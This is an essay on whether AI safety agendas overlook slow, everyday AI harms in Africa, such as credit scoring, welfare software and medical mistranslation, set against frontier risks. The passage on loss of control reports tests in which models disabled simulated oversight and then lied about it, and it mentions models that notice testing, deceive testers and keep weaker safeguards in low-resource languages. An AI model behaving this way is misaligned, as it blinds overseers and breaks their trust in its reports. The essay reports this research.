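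The essay's boldest claim is that deployment risks that might look ordinary elsewhere are "existential" in Africa because of their "slow violence". The phrase comes from Rob Nixon's *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011), a book about environmental damage. Nixon defines it as "a violence that occurs gradually and out of sight", spread over time and space, which people usually do not regard as violence. He opens with a 1991 World Bank memo, issued under Lawrence Summers's name, which called the economic logic of dumping toxic waste in the lowest-wage country "impeccable". Nixon observes that sending Africa poison that works over decades could pass for sound management, whereas sending weapons would have looked like an invasion.

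Nixon's main point is that slow harms, such as the gradual poisoning of a river, don't get the news coverage that a tsunami does. By the time people fall ill, the cause is hard to trace and nobody has counted the casualties, which makes prevention and compensation much harder to win in court or in parliament. Politicians also have little reason to act when the benefit will come after they have left office.

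Credit scoring fits this description fairly well. Each refusal is small, the applicant may never learn the reason, and the loss builds up over years in businesses that never grow. The comparison is weaker for welfare, because a family whose payment stops feels it within the month, and for translation, because a mistranslated prescription can kill someone in a day. Few outsiders notice these harms, as with Nixon's cases, but not all of them are slow.

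"Existential" has a specific meaning in debates about human extinction. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. Ord also thinks of such a catastrophe as a single decisive event. Orembo writes about threats to people's livelihoods, and sometimes to their lives, that may be existential for a household but that humanity would survive. An AI Now Institute lexicon entry used the word similarly when it described "existential hazards" for vulnerable populations in the Global South, beginning with autonomous weapons.

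Kasirzadeh offers one way to connect the two senses. She contrasts Ord's decisive event with an "accumulative" route, in which many smaller AI harms, such as disinformation, surveillance and economic disruption, gradually weaken institutions until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Slow violence could in principle contribute to that, and Nixon says it can fuel long-term conflicts. But Orembo does not make this argument, and it would need evidence that exclusion from credit or welfare in African countries weakens systems the whole world depends on. Without that evidence, she and the people who worry about extinction are using the same word for different things. Her case would lose little without the word, because a harm that ruins many people's lives can deserve a safety test for that reason.

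Ireri and colleagues apply the term "existential" to individual countries. A catastrophe costing $200 billion would be about 6 per cent of Britain's annual output but roughly 150 per cent of Kenya's, which they call an existential crisis for Kenya. They therefore propose counting an AI risk as severe if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost a country 5 per cent of its GDP. OpenAI's threshold for economic damage, by contrast, is hundreds of billions of dollars.

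But they also require the harm to be sudden. They would class a thousand deaths over a decade as a "societal impact" of AI and leave it to other methods, because they assume a society can more easily manage and recover from harm that is spread out. So even a safety framework designed specifically for Africa, by researchers who mostly work at African institutions, can leave out slow harm for a considered reason. Nixon gives reason to doubt that assumption, since a society can hardly manage a loss it has not noticed. If a scoring system turns away market traders for ten years, society's ability to manage the harm depends largely on whether anyone records the refusals.

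## The case that frontier dangers deserve priority, in Africa too

The argument for putting frontier dangers first begins with irreversible harm. Nobody can recall a new pathogen or a released open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run), whereas a ministry can restore a welfare payment and a bank can reconsider a loan, even if they often don't. People who hold this view may still take a refused loan seriously, but they want the few specialists who can test frontier models to work on outcomes that could kill thousands of people, because a society may get no second chance to prevent them. Ireri and colleagues note that Britain's institute commits its research agenda to the most serious emerging risks, which it lists as cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, criminal misuse and autonomous systems.

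In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Those that act early may adopt measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may suffer the harm first. They think the dilemma is worst where the scientific evidence is weakest, so this second edition concentrates on risks at the frontier and leaves most others to the UN Panel. More than 100 experts contributed, and Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were among the countries that nominated advisers.

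### Cyberattacks, pathogens and loss of control

In one competition, an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software, according to Bengio and colleagues. Criminals and state-linked groups were already using general-purpose AI, mostly to speed up familiar methods while people made the main decisions. The damage this added is harder to estimate. Bengio and colleagues cite an 87 per cent increase in ransomware and other destructive attacks, but judge that AI was probably a minor cause. Defenders can use the same skills to find and repair weaknesses first. According to the report, nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a whole attack by itself as of December 2025, when its evidence ends, but agents have become much more capable since.

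OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at solving problems with virology laboratory procedures. This doesn't show that a beginner could use the model to make a biological weapon. Researchers try to test that with "uplift studies", which compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet, using harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Earlier studies found little or no effect, though some were small and all soon became outdated. A more recent study found that models without the relevant safeguards helped substantially. An attacker would still need equipment, materials and practical skill.

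Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. Specialised biological tools have far less protection. Only 3 per cent of the 375 tools in one survey had any safeguards. A sceptic can fairly object that failing to rule out a danger is not the same as finding one. Supporters of priority would answer that this uncertainty is why governments need people who can test for the danger.

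The evidence is thinnest for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely difficult. Some experts think this could end in human extinction, and others think it implausible. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then gave false accounts of what they had done. The length of task that agents can complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. But Bengio and colleagues say the danger also depends on where people deploy a system and what access and permissions they give it. An agent that controls a power grid is more dangerous than the same agent answering customers' questions.

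### Why Africa would be hit harder

A person doesn't have to use AI to catch a disease that someone designed with its help. Bengio and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10 per cent of people use AI across much of Africa, which limits how many will receive a chatbot's bad medical advice but gives no protection from a pandemic or from an attack on a bank's computers. (It gives no protection from a lender's scoring system either, so this argument favours frontier risks over only some of Orembo's examples.)

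African health services would already be stretched when such a pandemic arrived. The continent has more than 160 public health emergencies a year, most of them outbreaks of infectious disease, according to Ireri and colleagues. A cyberattack would also do more damage where essential services have little spare capacity. Fewer than half of Africans have electricity that works all or most of the time, and a failure in one service can spread to others that rely on it.

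Recovery would also be harder for Kenya, which has about $10 billion in foreign reserves against Britain's $175 billion. Ireri and colleagues compare the two countries using a $200 billion catastrophe, which is somewhat artificial because Kenya has less for an attack to destroy. But a loss at their threshold of 5 per cent of GDP, roughly $6.5 billion, would still equal about two thirds of Kenya's reserves. African countries therefore have reason to care about frontier dangers even if none of them would cause extinction.

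### Scarce testers and existing law

Only a few governments can test frontier models, and testing is getting harder because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Cost alone is a serious obstacle for most African institutions. Ireri and colleagues estimate that researchers would need hardware costing between $40,000 and $300,000 or more, even second-hand, to run the largest open-weight models themselves. A data protection authority can investigate a lender without any of this equipment. The argument is that if the specialists who can test frontier models investigate lenders instead, nobody will be left to test the models.

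A related argument explains why so few countries take part. GovAI's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* acknowledges the view that only the few countries producing most cutting-edge AI have to coordinate to reduce most of the risk. This is reasonable when a developer can remove a danger before release, but less convincing when the danger depends on conditions not found in the developer's country, such as a hospital without reliable power.

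Supporters of giving frontier dangers priority can also point out that data protection, consumer and administrative laws already cover discrimination and exclusion. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* counts data protection laws in 36 of Africa's 54 countries.

Orembo would probably reply that a law helps little where nobody enforces it. African researchers who worry about frontier AI supply some of the best evidence for her point. The Agenda says weak enforcement leaves room for predatory lending. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) wrote that they knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its own society. They expected little change soon because money and expertise were short.

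The legal argument has another weakness. If an existing law were a reason to leave a harm out of AI safety, most of the frontier agenda would be left out too, because hacking and biological weapons are already illegal. 39 African countries have cybersecurity or cybercrime laws, and the Biological Weapons Convention has existed for decades. The argument is stronger when it rests on irreversibility. A court can order a bank to reconsider a loan but can do almost nothing for the victims of a pandemic, so prevention matters more for pandemics. Borrowers still have no help if the courts don't work, though safety-testing the lender's software would not make the courts work.

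### African work on catastrophic risk

Much of the African research on catastrophic AI risk comes from people connected with the ILINA Program, a research group in Nairobi that Cecil Abungu coordinates. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) asked what Global South countries could do about AI that pursues goals contrary to human values and causes serious damage worldwide. A year later, Abungu and different co-authors argued that general concern about AI would not be enough, and that these countries must pay attention to "highly capable AI" in particular, meaning future systems that match or surpass people at economically valuable tasks.

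Abungu and colleagues describe six dangers: a harsher economy, more destructive wars, lasting authoritarian rule, manipulation, the subordination of local cultures, and mass death from AI whose goals conflict with human welfare. Their case rests on how these dangers would interact with existing weaknesses. Africa had more than 50 conflicts between non-state groups in 2017, and many such groups would use more effective weapons. Firms in rich countries might bring back and automate the telephone and computer work they now send to poorer ones. A government that already jails its critics could use AI to watch far more of them.

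Orembo would recognise most of these dangers, since they would come from ordinary use by companies and states, and several would develop slowly. Abungu and his co-authors differ from her in emphasising timing and how powerful the system is. Once a system is available over the internet, people will use virtual private networks to get round a government's attempt to block it, and the data centres may be in another country. They therefore want Global South governments to appoint expert groups on highly capable AI and form coalitions to press developers and Western governments while the technology is still being built.

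The forecast of mass death is the weakest part of the argument, because it relies on theory and on small misbehaviours, such as an AI system exploiting a glitch to win a game. The point about timing doesn't depend on that forecast, because a country that waits until an imported system has arrived will have less influence over its design, whether the worry is surveillance or extinction.

Ireri and colleagues, Abungu among them, have since turned this concern into scenarios that testers could use. In one, a model produces incitement tailored to local ethnic or political divisions during a conflict. They propose that AI specialists estimate what a model can do, while African health officials, biosecurity specialists and conflict analysts estimate the consequences. Testing a frontier system together with local institutions is close to what Orembo asks for, but they reserve this approach for sudden,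 large-scale harm.

### The plan in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*

Abungu also co-wrote *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* with 24 others. The paper draws on existing sources, including national policies, the African Union's AI strategy and published cases, which it groups under the International AI Safety Report's three headings. To measure what governments were doing, it uses the Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey of 138 countries. The index found some activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI in 11 of the 41 African countries it assessed. Only Kenya had evidence in all three of the index's categories: government frameworks, government actions and the work of other organisations. The survey period ended in November 2023, so newer policies are missing.

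The paper gives the most space to malicious use. Besides surveillance and election disinformation, this category includes false health information during epidemics, pressure from foreign powers through the companies that supply technology, autonomous weapons, terrorist propaganda, fraud, and sexual images made without consent. The quality of the evidence varies. The paper describes criminals in Ghana who use deepfakes to impersonate relatives in mobile money scams, which is a clear use of AI. It also cites about 840 million cyber threats recorded in Kenya in the last three months of 2024, but that total does not show how many involved AI.

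The paper's malfunction category covers tools that are unreliable or biased because developers trained them mainly on Western data, and diagnostic systems that stop when the power fails. The systemic risks are to work and the environment. Kenya's outsourcing association counts almost two million digital workers, and AI could take over many of their tasks. Data centres may compete for water in dry regions, and discarded hardware adds to electronic waste. One site in Accra already receives an estimated 15,000 tons of it.

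Despite this breadth, the list has no entry for biological weapons. One heading mentions "loss of control", but the text under it covers drones, mercenaries and armed groups that might seize military AI. The paper includes existential harm in its definition of AI safety, but its examples are much closer to Orembo's concerns than to the loss-of-control chapter by Bengio and colleagues.

The paper traces Africa's exposure to several conditions that reinforce one another. Many states have fragile democratic institutions and do not enforce their laws. Especially in rural areas, government may be too distant to correct a false rumour before it spreads. African firms and ministries depend on foreign models and cloud services, and the continent has less than 1 per cent of the world's supercomputers, so local groups have difficulty evaluating frontier models. Automation could also undercut the economic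 strategy of attracting work with low wages. The paper places this dependence in a longer history of outside powers undermining African sovereignty.

Their plan has five parts:

- base AI governance on human rights, with legal safeguards and a say for the communities that AI affects;
- set up an African AI safety institute;
- teach people about AI and its risks through schools, free online courses and public campaigns;
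- build an early warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with benchmarks for at least 25 African languages;
- hold an annual African Union forum, with a mandate of at least ten years, to report on incidents, draft model regulations and negotiate jointly with technology companies.

The proposed institute would test locally developed models and seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier ones. The paper explains why all five parts of the plan are desirable, but it does not cost them, rank them, or estimate how likely each risk is. It therefore offers very little guidance on where to start to a finance ministry that can fund only one part.

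### Whether the two kinds of risk compete

Orembo could accept everything said about severity and still answer that a probable harm today may outweigh an uncertain one later. The usual way to compare them is to multiply each harm's size by its probability. Suppose AI adds a one in 1,000 chance each year of an epidemic that kills 500,000 Africans. The expected toll is then 500 deaths a year, which most people would probably consider worse than 100,000 refused loans. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected toll is five deaths a year, and the refused loans might reasonably take priority. Nobody knows which probability is nearer the truth, and Bengio and colleagues call the likelihood of loss of control "unusually ambiguous".

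The sum also leaves out how much difference an extra tester would make. A Kenyan team that repeated a British test of whether a model will help with pathogens might add little, but its study of a Kenyan lender might be the only one. Someone who thinks frontier dangers are far worse could still want the Kenyan team to study the lender. Ireri and colleagues would object that British tests omit African conditions, so some frontier work will also go undone unless African teams do it.

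All this matters only if work on one kind of risk detracts from work on the other. Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments suggest that public concern about one doesn't reduce concern about the other. International reports give more reason to suspect competition, since Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm from the 2026 International AI Safety Report when they narrowed its scope. Even there the loss was partial, because they expected the UN Panel to cover the wider harms.

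Abungu and colleagues write that poverty, conflict and weak institutions already absorb much of poorer countries' attention and resources, leaving little for emerging technology of any kind. These problems may compete with frontier dangers for governments' attention more than present AI harms do. Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* describes the missing capacity as skilled researchers, evidence on local effects, testing platforms and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. An institution could use nearly all of that capacity for either kind of AI risk.

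Money is the part of the dispute with the least evidence. Neither Orembo nor the African papers on catastrophic risk compare what funders spend on frontier tests with what they spend on studies of credit or welfare systems. Even that comparison would show only an imbalance. To show that the two kinds of work compete for money, someone would have to find a funder or institute that cut one to pay for the other. Competition for staff time is easier to judge, since an evaluator who spends a month studying cyberattacks can't spend it studying loan decisions. Ireri and colleagues recommend saving some of that time with tests that can detect several types of risk at once. For example, testing whether a model behaves safely in Swahili could reveal both a dangerous medical mistranslation and a way around the safeguards against weapons advice.

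## What the safety agenda covers and leaves out

People do mention the African harms that Orembo says the safety agenda overlooks. Speakers in Geneva talked about automated credit decisions, discrimination and neglected languages, and the Panel documented dangerous mistranslations. Orembo's charge holds up better if it means that nobody tests for these harms, because much of this came under headings other than safety, and most testing is done under the safety heading.

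### Guterres's four priorities

Guterres's priorities were safety, red lines, capacity and transparency, and he put human rights under red lines. According to the United Nations text, he said that AI must never strip away dignity or entrench discrimination, and that humans must make high-stakes decisions, such as those in justice, healthcare and policing, and answer for the result, though machines may inform them. This covers a good deal of what Orembo calls deployment risk. But he proposed no way to find out whether a system had crossed a red line. His common baselines and verification methods fall under safety, and he didn't extend his proposed child-safety tests to adults applying for a loan or a benefit.

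In the part of his speech on capacity, Guterres discussed development. He said private investment in AI infrastructure approached half a trillion dollars in 2025, and that public investment in AI capacity for developing countries was "a rounding error" by comparison. He promised the General Assembly recommendations for a Global Fund for AI, which would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. More than 20 member states had already nominated centres for a knowledge-sharing network. An African testing body could use all of this, but Guterres did not mention testing here. He presented developing countries as places that lack technology and did not discuss the harm that technology might do there.

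Guterres used "transparency" to refer to AI's environmental footprint. He wanted every major AI company to disclose the carbon, water and land its systems use, and to run every data centre on renewable energy by 2030. By that year, he said, data centres could use enough water to meet the needs of everyone in sub-Saharan Africa for a year. That is a serious concern for the region, but nothing he proposed under "transparency" would help a loan applicant learn why a system had turned her down.

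### Credit in the human rights session

At least one of Orembo's examples came up in the human rights session, which ran at the same time as the one on safety. The United Nations' automatic transcript, *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*, records Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, describing the frustration of trying to change a doctor's appointment through an automated system. He then asked delegates to imagine the same lack of accountability in decisions about "whether you are hired, whether you can get credit". He said human oversight is real only if an identified person has the authority, competence, time and independence to change or stop a system. Linda Bonyo, founder of the African legal organisation Lawyers Hub and co-chair of the session, spoke up for gig workers in Kenya who are managed by algorithms.

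Türk pointed out that international human rights law is binding, whereas developers' agreements with safety institutes are voluntary. A woman refused a loan because of her sex would probably gain more from a discrimination law than from a safety institute. But a legal remedy comes after the damage, whereas a safety evaluation can find a fault before anyone is hurt. Türk wanted precaution as well as remedies. He called for impact assessments of AI systems and compared AI with new medicines, which go through years of trials before they reach the market.

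The European Union's AI Act covers both safety and rights. Leonardo Cervera Navas of the European Data Protection Supervisor told the safety session that the Act rests on one treaty article for health and safety and another for privacy and other fundamental rights. The Dialogue in Geneva could therefore have treated the two subjects together, but it separated them. Although rights had their own cluster, a report by five civil society coalitions, summarised by the Balkan Civil Society Development Network, found gaps in how the Dialogue integrated human rights and represented marginalised groups.

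Gaps in national regulation add to the problem with the UN's headings. The Emirati adviser in the safety session observed that a country may regulate AI strictly in banking because it already regulates banks, but have no equivalent oversight in fields that have no regulator. If that pattern holds, a lender's scoring system is more likely to be scrutinized than a ministry's welfare software, whichever heading the UN puts the harm under.

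### Who spoke in the safety session

Orembo reports that a delegate from Pakistan criticised a small group of countries and companies for writing the safety standards. The United Nations transcript confirms this, and the speech was closer to Orembo's argument than her summary suggests. The delegate called safety "contextual, shaped by language, culture, and local realities" and warned that standards written without developing countries would be exported rather than jointly made. The delegate also wanted safety to include the capacity to evaluate AI, because "a nation cannot trust what it cannot assess". Pakistan's government had therefore raised several of Orembo's premises at the safety session three weeks before she published them.

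Orembo's account of South Africa is harder to confirm. She writes that it demanded frameworks that reflect the realities of developing countries. In the transcript, the South African delegate credits the G7, OECD and EU frameworks with helping to establish a shared baseline and warns that pursuing digital sovereignty could create regulatory silos, but does not make this demand. However, the transcription software seems to have lost some words near the end, where a sentence beginning "Otherwise" refers to nothing before it, so the delegate may have made the demand there. Bangladesh did make the demand, asking that standards reflect "diverse development realities, languages, and cultures". Orembo also says that scientists in the session warned about models deceiving people, but that warning is in the Panel's report, not in the transcript.

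South Africa and Ethiopia were the only African governments to speak. The chairs called Botswana and Togo, but nobody came forward. Kenya, the only African member of the institutes' network, did not speak. Ethiopia's delegate described the country's AI institute and planned AI university, asked for common terminology and compatible standards, and warned that fragmented rules could widen inequality. These points are much closer to Guterres's case than to Orembo's. A speaker for UN coordinators in five countries, including Angola and Eswatini, came closer to Orembo's point about institutions by asking for regulators, judges and civil servants equipped to oversee AI.

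Neither African government described a harm that AI had done to its own citizens. Brazil gave the fullest list of what automated decisions can affect, including public services, jobs, healthcare and credit, and asked for independent audits and safeguards against discrimination. The Universal Postal Union mentioned the right to contest a decision when it discussed automated systems that hold parcels.

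Two short speeches in a session on compatibility are weak evidence of what African governments care about. Travel was also difficult for some participants. A speaker for India's Center for Responsible AI was replacing a colleague who couldn't get a visa in time, and Bonyo mentioned similar trouble among Africans who did reach Geneva. Still, the African governments that spoke mostly asked for coordination and inclusion, so powerful countries are not solely to blame for the absence of African cases.

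In their closing remarks, the session's two co-chairs dropped the earlier points about credit, discrimination and the right to contest a decision. They kept the demands for tests that reflect different languages and populations and for safeguards against deepfakes. Sam Gregory of WITNESS, which works with human rights defenders and journalists on faked media, had asked the chairs to include information integrity in their summary. He argued that people who hear the word "safe" think of catastrophe, while the most widespread harm, constant doubt about what is real, is already happening. He seems to have persuaded the chairs, and an African delegation might have done the same with an equally specific request about credit or welfare.

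Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that the Co-Chairs' summary of the Dialogue carries less political weight because governments do not negotiate it.

### The 118 countries

Costa Rica's minister told the session that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, were not meaningfully engaged in the main international discussions of AI governance. The UN's advisory body on AI published that count in 2024. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, repeated it in its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), which UN Geneva's *AI's $4.8 trillion future* (2025) announced in April 2025. The minister got the figure from the Panel, which had taken it from UNCTAD's report.

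The advisers counted only whether countries were party to seven initiatives: the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, declarations from the G7, the Global Partnership on AI, and the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and the Council of Europe's AI convention. They found that 118 countries, 48 of them in Africa, were party to none. By July 2026 that figure no longer described who was taking part, since 163 countries had sent delegations to Geneva.

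Governments were still settling what AI safety meant when they met in Seoul in May 2024. Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk*, a critical account of the summits, argues that the debate narrowed there. Countries focused on malicious uses, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, and agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks. Sixteen companies volunteered to publish safety frameworks. If that account is right, the meaning of safety narrowed at a meeting where few African governments had a say. This helps explain why the agenda overlooks harms in Africa, though it doesn't prove that the outcome would have been different if more African governments had been involved.

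### What the Panel found

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) supports Orembo most strongly on method. It states that the unit of evaluation must be the deployed system, including the model, tools, environment and users, "not the model alone". This is close to her claim that risk is relational. But the statement follows a warning about AI agents, and someone who tests agents may take "environment" to mean the software in which the agent works. The list also omits courts, regulators and appeal offices, on which much of her argument depends.

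The Panel also found that the Global South is disproportionately exposed to AI risks because it depends on foreign software, has less capacity to withstand or repair damage, and has data gaps that make systems perform worse. Orembo summarises this fairly, but the finding comes from the chapter on security, which also covers cyberattacks and loss of control. The Panel elsewhere applies the same reasoning to misuse. People who want African governments to put frontier dangers first can therefore cite the finding as readily as the critics can.

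Orembo writes that the Panel warned that AI systems are least predictable in low-resource environments, but the United Nations report contains no such finding. The Panel's points are narrower. Models produce unsafe outputs more readily in low-resource languages than in English. Clinically validated tools can fail if nobody has taken account of local infrastructure and social conditions. Safeguards against misuse may not fit local habits, for example when a scam in East Africa uses mobile money and a local language. These findings mostly show that systems perform worse, not that they are less predictable. A translation model that fails every time in one language is predictable. It is reasonable to infer that performance is harder to predict where few people have studied it, but the Panel did not draw that conclusion, so Orembo's argument about under-measured risks has less direct support than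 her essay suggests.

The report also describes successes in places with few resources. In India, AI helped to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. The screening saved the sight of thousands because an existing care network made sure that patients received treatment. Studies in Kenya found better outcomes when clinicians had AI support. In the Panel's view, health benefits generally appeared where referrals, clinical staff and follow-up care were already in place. The benefits of AI therefore depend on local conditions as much as its harms do, and a poor country with a good clinic network may do well.

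The Panel says that evidence on the effects of AI comes mostly from rich, English-language settings. Economic studies concentrate on advanced economies, large firms and formal jobs, so policies based on them may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. Even the Panel's main example of the same technology having different results under different institutions comes from two rich countries. Employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15 per cent in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The comparison is loose, since it compares one age group in America with a broader result in Denmark, but the conclusion that institutions can change the results is Orembo's own.

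The report discusses only one of her four examples, medical translation. It leaves out credit scoring, digital identity and automated welfare, though the Panel does describe some of the problems behind them. It finds that biased AI can discriminate, with a disproportionate effect in "global majority communities", and that opaque automated decisions make it harder for people to get justice and a remedy.

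The gap probably results from the report's scope, which is mainly general-purpose AI. The report presents task-specific systems, which would include a conventional credit-scoring program, largely as a success, with measurable gains in health, education and farming. The Panel also considers them easier to govern in high-stakes fields, and its examples are medical. That view is reasonable for a program that screens for eye disease, because a health regulator can check its results against patients' diagnoses. It doesn't obviously apply to a program that screens borrowers, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

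Neither of the two international assessments has made harms from ordinary scoring and eligibility software a main subject. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* left bias and privacy to the Panel, and its lead writer told the safety session that the UN's scientists take the broader view while the safety report examines frontier risks in depth. But the Panel has also concentrated on general-purpose systems.

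The Panel's plans do not yet fill this gap. Its seven examples of areas where it cannot draw confident conclusions include productivity, biological weapons and the environment, but the effects of automated decisions in developing countries are not listed separately. The Panel may issue shorter briefs on subjects such as child safety, courts or financial markets, some of which could touch on Orembo's cases. It has also offered to take on new tasks set by member states, so African governments could ask for a brief on credit or welfare systems.

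### What the safety institutes test

Orembo writes that the institutes' agendas centre on weapons, cyberattacks, deception and unsafe autonomous behaviour. The British government's description of its own institute is consistent with this. Seema Malhotra, a Foreign Office minister, told the safety session that the AI Security Institute works to understand advanced AI systems by developing evaluation methods, testing safeguards and assessing risks. She said its partners abroad were also working towards a shared understanding of frontier risks.

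When Malhotra turned to Africa, she described a different programme, AI for Development, which supports 13 AI labs and aims to build tools in more than 40 African languages. She presented that work as development and the institute's work as safety, so the British government divides the subject much as the UN does. This division would matter less if the two programmes shared their findings, since people who build a tool in an African language are likely to notice its failures early.

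The institutes have also run their own tests in different languages. Qinghua Lu, a Panel member from CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, described a joint exercise in which members of the institutes' network applied common methods to different languages and compared the results. Lu added that benchmark scores are only a starting point, and that countries should collect evidence about how systems behave in local use so that trusted organisations can combine it across borders without exposing confidential information. This would meet much of Orembo's demand, but Lu was describing a proposal rather than existing practice.

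Testers also check for bias, but *Safe for Whom?* found that they usually look for it in an isolated model. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, warned the safety session that less than 5 per cent of the material in some benchmarks that testers had regarded as gold standards might represent the global majority. Passing a bias test based on such a benchmark may show little about how a system treats people in Nairobi. Buolamwini also wanted incident reports to record who was harmed, because a report that names only the model gives no basis for a remedy.

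The Panel's chapter on measurement has a similar emphasis. It describes six obstacles to good testing: developers control the information, models memorise answers, many tests have become too easy, models can deceive testers, models may notice they are being tested, and agents are difficult to assess. None of these concerns the country or language in which people use a system. However, one of the Panel's remedies, continuous measurement, could reveal a pattern of failures in one country if people there had somewhere to report them. It involves following a system after release, with real users and real tasks, and collecting reports of incidents.

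These descriptions support Orembo on what the institutes emphasise, but they don't show how much of each institute's work deals with bias, language or social effects. That would take a count of its evaluations by subject and place. The balance may also change. Finlay told the session that a Global South Safety Report was forthcoming. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input for the Global Dialogue*, the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments are meant to expand evidence on the use and safety of frontier AI in the Global South. The Center asked for stronger implementation and for procedures to discontinue tools that fail to respect rights. The commitments could improve the testing of a chatbot in a Kenyan clinic, but they probably wouldn't cover a simple program that rejects loan applications, because they are about frontier AI.

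### Covered, mentioned or absent

In the table, a harm is "covered" if a source offers evidence or a test for it, and "mentioned" if someone raised it without either. The last column combines the institutes' descriptions of their work and the wider review of safety evaluations.

| Harm | Guterres's speech | Safety session | Panel's report | Safety evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in neglected languages | Absent | Mentioned | Covered | Covered for some languages |
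| Discrimination | Mentioned | Mentioned | Covered in general | Covered, mostly in isolated models |
| Exclusion from credit | Absent | Mentioned | Absent | Outside the institutes' stated focus |
| Automated welfare with no appeal | Human decisions mentioned in general | Public services mentioned in general | Lack of remedies mentioned in general | Outside the institutes' stated focus |
| Digital identity that people cannot refuse | Absent | Absent | Absent | Outside the institutes' stated focus |

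Orembo's charge is too strong for language and discrimination, where she could better criticise the quality and reach of the tests. It is about right for credit and welfare, where speakers recognised that AI can do harm but proposed no specific test. Digital identity best fits her description of a blind spot, but AI matters least in that example, since a programme that citizens can't refuse would be just as compulsory if clerks ran it on paper.

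## Whether a tested model stays safe in African languages

Language is the easiest part of the dispute to measure, because a tester can ask a model the same question in English and Swahili and compare the answers. A poor result in Swahili can mean that the model is less competent in that language and would, for example, mistranslate a prescription. It can also mean that the model's safeguards are weaker in Swahili, so it helps with a crime that it would refuse to help with in English. Orembo's evidence is about competence, whereas the safety institutes' main multilingual test was about safeguards.

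### Why models get worse outside English

Language models learn from text, and some languages have far more of it than others. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) classes a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1 per cent of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. Spanish makes up 4.41 per cent of the archive, almost 1,500 times the share of Haitian Creole, at 0.003 per cent. Medical text is scarcer still, so a model may have learned a language's word for "mass" from sentences about collections of things without ever seeing it used for a breast lump.

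Okafor (2025), in *Multilingual NLP for African Healthcare*, also attributes African languages' lag to linguistic complexity and limited computing power. More text would help only if its quality is good. Nigatu, Mamo and colleagues examined translation data for Afan Oromo, Amharic and Tigrinya in *Evaluating Machine Translation Datasets for Low-Web Data Languages*. They warn that putting quantity ahead of quality can produce tools that work badly and repeat social biases.

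African languages are also at a technical disadvantage. Before a model processes a sentence, software splits it into tokens, which are often shorter than a word. Sequences that are common in the training text are more likely to become single tokens, so a frequent English word is usually one token, while a Tigrinya word may break into many. The same message then costs more to process in Tigrinya and takes up more of the limited text a model can handle at once. The model also has to build the meaning from pieces that were rare in its training.

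After a model's initial training, developers add safeguards by training it on examples of dangerous requests and suitable refusals. Most of these examples are in English. This training partly carries over to other languages because the model represents sentences with similar meanings in similar ways. It carries over less well to languages the model handles poorly. A model that misinterprets a Swahili request may not connect it with the English requests it has learned to refuse.

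### The Tigrinya mistranslations

The mistranslations Orembo takes from the Panel are in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. According to the United Nations report, machine translation has translated smallpox as syphilis and gonorrhoea as diabetes, as well as antibiotics as insecticides.

All of these errors come from *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, a November 2025 conference paper by Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues. The researchers tested Google Translate, partly because doctors already use it when they have no interpreter. They translated 500 English sentences into Tigrinya and 500 into Amharic. Half the sentences came from World Health Organization health information and half from a Boston hospital's discharge notes, which tell patients what treatment they have had and what to do at home. Native speakers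 judged whether each translation kept the meaning and how much clinical harm a mistake could do. A physician who speaks both languages then checked their judgements.

Across the two languages, 46.6 per cent of the translated discharge notes and 38.5 per cent of the translated health information lost the original meaning. In both languages, more than 17 per cent of the mistranslations from discharge notes carried a high clinical risk. In Amharic, 7.75 per cent of the mistranslations from discharge notes were life-threatening, while only one mistranslated sentence from the health information was.

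A patient using Google Translate would probably not encounter errors this often. The researchers wanted to collect many kinds of error, so they included sentences that came out very differently when the software translated them back into English. They did not follow any patients, so the study doesn't show that anyone took the wrong medicine. Their smaller pilot study is better for comparing languages, because it used 50 sentences picked at random from the discharge notes. Only three of the 50 Arabic translations were inadequate, and none carried more than a moderate risk, while Bengali, Amharic and Tigrinya all had life-threatening errors.

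Some of the mistakes would make a reader suspicious, such as an Amharic translation that turned advice to "wean down" a medication into an instruction to cut off breasts. The more dangerous ones read like ordinary medical advice. In one sentence, the software dropped the "non" from "strict non-weight bearing", so a patient meant to keep weight off a limb would have read the opposite. In another, it left out a drug's name but kept the dose. It also changed a warning about gaining 5 pounds to 5 kilograms, which would delay the patient's call to the doctor.

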